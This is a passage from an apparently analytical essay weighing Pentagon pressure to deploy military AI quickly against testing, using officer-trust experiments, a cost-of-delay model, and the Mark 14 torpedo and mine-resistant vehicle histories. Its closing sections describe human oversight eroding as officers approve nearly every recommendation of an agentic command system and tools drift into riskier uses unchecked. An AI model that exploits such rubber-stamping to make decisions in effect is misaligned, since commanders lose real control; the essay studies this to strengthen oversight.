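
### Whether developers can fix failures as they appear

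The January memo calls for "rapid iteration where failure accelerates learning", with feedback from users within days and updates "faster than the enemy can adapt". Software companies have good reason to work this way, since a developer who finds a fault in a chatbot can correct it for every user the same afternoon, while repairing a ship's hull may require a dry dock.

The method works only if somebody notices the failure, traces it to the software and can repair the damage. A clerk who gets the wrong mileage rate will probably notice when the claim comes back, but a planner whose tool leaves a village off a map may never find out. Palantir reportedly added tools to Maven after the Minab strike, which is the kind of learning the memo describes, but they came too late to protect the children in the school.

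The memo also makes failures less likely to be discovered. Besides the monthly reports on deployment speed, it directs the Chief Digital and AI Office to measure each AI system's usage and effect on missions, which will be the main basis for future funding decisions. It does not call for a count of errors or near misses. A project leader who suspends a tool for two weeks to investigate a fault will therefore look worse in that month's report than one who keeps the tool running.

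### Whether troops adopt what they trust

The Pentagon's 2022 plan for responsible AI was based on the assumption that troops will not use a system they distrust, so testing it well should get it into use sooner. According to GAO's October audit, one division of the Chief Digital and AI Office was responsible for speeding up adoption by building trust through rigorous assessment. GAO itself writes that responsible development is critical so that troops can "quickly and confidently adopt" AI.

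If this is right, speed and safety conflict much less than Hegseth suggests. But supporters of this view often assume it without showing that it is true. For example, a paper on AI in military decisions from RUSI, a London defence think tank, "builds on the premise" that trust is essential to adoption.

*AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko 2026) reports how officers at two US war colleges rated their trust in imaginary AI systems in October 2023, with nine features of each system varied at random. On a scale from 0 to 1, the highest level of precision raised trust by about 0.11 compared with the lowest, international regulation raised it by about 0.09 compared with none, and full autonomy lowered it by about 0.09 compared with shared control. Whether a rival such as China also had the technology made no real difference. Precision and oversight, which assurance is meant to provide, therefore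 affected these officers' trust more than a rival having the technology did. However, none of the nine features was testing, and trusting an imaginary system is not the same as using a real one.

The other experiment, with West Point cadets, did mention testing. Kahn and colleagues found that the cadets were more willing to rely on an adviser they believed others had tested, and the same was true when the adviser was human. But the researchers chose at random whether the advice was right, so the "tested" adviser was no more accurate than the other. A department could therefore get much of the same increase in trust by announcing tests without carrying them out properly.

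There is also evidence that people adopt tools without trusting them. Lushenko (2023), in *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies*, warned that officers may support systems they have little trust in. An officer may approve a system because superiors want it or rivals have one. The rapid growth of GenAI.mil also suggests adoption without trust, since it came before the Pentagon had a common framework for assessing the models.

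GenAI.mil does not fully refute the 2022 plan. Someone told to use a chatbot may try it on a memo but still refuse to rely on it for a patrol route, and that deeper adoption is what matters in war. Distrust can also appear later, after a failure. In experiments published in 2015, Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey found that people who had watched an algorithm make mistakes were less willing to bet on it, even when they had seen it outperform a human. The Patriot system is a military example. After the second shoot-down in 2003, the Air Force stopped Patriot crews from firing without permission.

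BGR reports both wide use of GenAI.mil and doubts about it, but nobody seems to have measured whether the doubters would use it more if they had seen good test results. The Pentagon could find out by giving some units a tool with its test results and known limits, giving others only the tool, and comparing after six months how often each group used it and how often they were right to use it.

### When a delay is worth its cost

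A simple model shows what the two sides disagree about. Suppose a delay of *d* months for testing and repairs reduces the probability of a serious failure from *p*₀ to *p*₁. Each month of delay forgoes a benefit *b*, and a failure would cost a loss *L*. The delay is worth its cost if

*d* × *b* < (*p*₀ − *p*₁) × *L*

Suppose testing cuts the probability of failure from 10% to 2%, and a failure would cause 100 units of harm. Testing then prevents an expected 8 units of harm (0.08 × 100). If the system provides 2 units of benefit a month, testing is worth a delay of up to four months. If it provides 10 units a month, the limit is 0.8 months, or a little over three weeks.

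Four months is the longest delay that breaks even, but the best delay is usually shorter because early tests tend to find the most. If the first month cuts the risk from 10% to 5%, it gains 5 units and loses 2. If the second month cuts the risk to 3%, it gains 2 units and loses 2, so there is no reason to add a third month that would achieve less.

Giving the system to a larger force does not by itself change the limit. With 20 brigades instead of one, the loss rises to 2,000 units and the benefit to 40 units a month, so the limit is still four months. The limit rises when all the brigades fail together and cannot help each other. If one brigade's supply plan is wrong, its neighbours can lend it fuel, but if all 20 plans are wrong on the same day, the loss might be 10,000 units, which would raise the limit to 20 months.

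It also matters whether anyone can undo the harm. If a faulty tool does 10 units of damage a month and staff fix it after one month, the loss is only 10 units, and the longest worthwhile delay falls to about 12 days. Hegseth's memo seems to be written for this situation. But a later update cannot reverse deaths from a mistaken strike. Delay can also do permanent harm, since soldiers may die for lack of a system that was nearly ready.

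The model's main weakness is that officials rarely know the numbers. Showing that a failure rate is below 2% takes about 150 trials without a failure. If testing cuts the risk only from 10% to 8%, the limit in the first example falls from four months to one. Time spent waiting for a signature doesn't reduce the risk. The model also adds up gains and losses as if they fell on the same people, but a faster strike may benefit an army while the mistakes kill foreign civilians.

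### The Mark 14 torpedo

The US Navy entered the Second World War with a barely tested submarine torpedo, the Mark 14. Each one cost about $10,000, and the Navy had not fired one with a live warhead at a target ship before the war.

The torpedo had three serious faults. It ran about three metres too deep, partly because the Navy had tested it with practice heads lighter than the real warhead. Its magnetic exploder, meant to go off beneath a ship, often went off early or not at all. Its contact exploder tended to jam when the torpedo hit a ship squarely. Each fault hid the next, because a torpedo that passed under a ship did not test its contact exploder.

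Submarine captains reported the torpedo failures from the start, but the Navy's Bureau of Ordnance blamed the crews. In June 1942 officers in Australia fired torpedoes through a fishing net and used the holes to measure how deep the torpedoes ran. The Pacific Fleet switched off the magnetic exploder a year later. The Navy corrected the contact exploder only in the autumn of 1943, after engineers at Pearl Harbor dropped torpedoes on to a steel plate and found that about seven in ten failed when they hit squarely.

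At that failure rate, five square hits in peacetime would have had a 99.8% chance of producing at least one dud, and the torpedoes would have cost about $50,000. The delay would have done almost no harm, since the Navy was not fighting anyone. In the model, *b* is close to zero in peacetime, which makes peacetime the best time to test. Hegseth wants officials to weigh risks "as if we were at war", which gives up this advantage. His defenders can answer that the war with Iran began seven weeks after he signed the memo, so peacetime may be shorter than expected.

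The Mark 14 torpedo is evidence against the idea that failures get corrected as they appear. Its failures appeared in the first weeks of the war, but correcting them all took nearly two years because the torpedo's designers also judged the complaints about it. Haste did not cause these failures, since the Navy had years to test the torpedo but limited testing to save money.

### The mine-resistant vehicles

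In Iraq, delay was the greater danger. Roadside bombs killed more US troops than anything else, and the troops mostly travelled in flat-bottomed Humvees. In February 2005 Marines in western Iraq urgently requested 1,169 mine-resistant vehicles, whose V-shaped hulls deflect blasts to the sides. Little happened until May 2007, when Robert Gates, the defence secretary, made the vehicles his department's top priority. The department eventually bought about 27,000 for more than $40 billion.

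The programme ordered from several manufacturers at once and began production before it had finished testing. The vehicles had faults that more testing might have caught. They were top-heavy, and in 2008 three American soldiers drowned in Afghanistan when their vehicle rolled into a canal. But if the vehicles prevented even ten deaths a month, delaying them four months for more testing would have led to 40 more deaths, which is probably more than the testing would have prevented.

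Officials credited the mine-resistant vehicles with saving thousands of lives, but the economists Chris Rohlfs and Ryan Sullivan disputed this in 2012. They found that moving troops from unarmoured vehicles to armoured Humvees had saved many lives, but that switching to the much more expensive mine-resistant vehicles had not clearly saved more. Either way, it was right to get better armour to the troops quickly.

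Three things made speed safer here than it would be for many AI systems. South Africa and Rhodesia had used V-shaped hulls since the 1970s, so engineers understood how they worked. The programme still ran the most important test, which was to set off explosives under sample vehicles. And a rollover harms one crew, who know at once what went wrong.

The Marines lost two years between 2005 and 2007 mainly because officials doubted the need for the vehicles and did not want to pay for them, so abolishing every test would have left most of the delay in place. The Pentagon's inspector general later criticised how the Marine Corps had handled the request.

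### Scaling requirements to consequences

Critics of the Pentagon's approach want to protect testing or make it compulsory. The Democrats Elizabeth Warren and Donald Norcross called the cuts to the test office "dangerous", according to Bloomberg Government's *Hegseth Pressed by Democrats Over Cuts to Pentagon Test Office* (2025). The Stimson Center's *Gutting Military Testing Office May Be the Deadliest Move Yet* predicts that money wasted on faulty weapons will eventually far exceed the savings. In Britain, critics writing in War on the Rocks want mandatory testing for military AI. They concede that safeguards may disadvantage a military against an enemy without them, and that even continuous testing will not prevent all harm.

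A single compulsory test for all military AI would be too strict for writing memos or too lax for targeting. The middle position is to scale the requirements to the consequences of failure, as the British risk ratings try to do. The table applies the delay model to five cases with invented numbers, and assumes in each case that testing cuts the probability of failure by eight percentage points.

| Use | Loss from failure | Benefit per month | Longest worthwhile delay |
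|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting memos | 5 | 2 | 6 days |
| Planning supplies for an exercise | 50 | 2 | 2 months |
| Recommending targets, in peacetime | 1,000 | 5 | 16 months |
| Recommending targets, in a major war | 1,000 | 50 | 7 weeks |
| Stopping drones over a base under attack | 100 | 40 | 6 days |

Hegseth is roughly right about the first and last rows, and his critics are right about the third. The fourth row is the hardest to judge, because both the benefit and the possible loss are large. Even in that case, seven weeks is long enough for a good deal of testing.

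The weak point of this approach is that people gradually put tools to riskier uses. Suppose a headquarters adopts a tool that lists shortages of spare parts, and it passes a light test. A few months later, staff ask it to rank units by readiness. Planners then start leaving the lowest-ranked units out of operations without checking why they ranked low. The tool now influences who goes into battle, although nobody has changed the software or decided to use it for that. On GenAI.mil, where Stanley wants to offer models at higher classification levels, users could start many such new uses at once.

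A tool can also become riskier while its official use stays the same. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) describes a system that continually reassigns tasks as the condition of units changes. Officers have the least time to intervene when operations are busiest, and once they approve nearly every recommendation, the system is in effect making the decisions. A high approval rate is hard to interpret because it can mean that the system has improved or that officers have stopped checking its recommendations. The paper therefore recommends recording how often operators reject a recommendation, and why.

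Technical limits can make drift easier to see. If the spare-parts tool can't access operational plans, someone has to request a new connection before planners can use it on them, and that request can trigger a stricter test. But an officer can still copy the rankings into a plan by hand. By the time anyone notices, the headquarters may depend on the tool, and its staff will have a strong reason to treat the stricter test as an obstacle for the Barrier Removal Board to remove.
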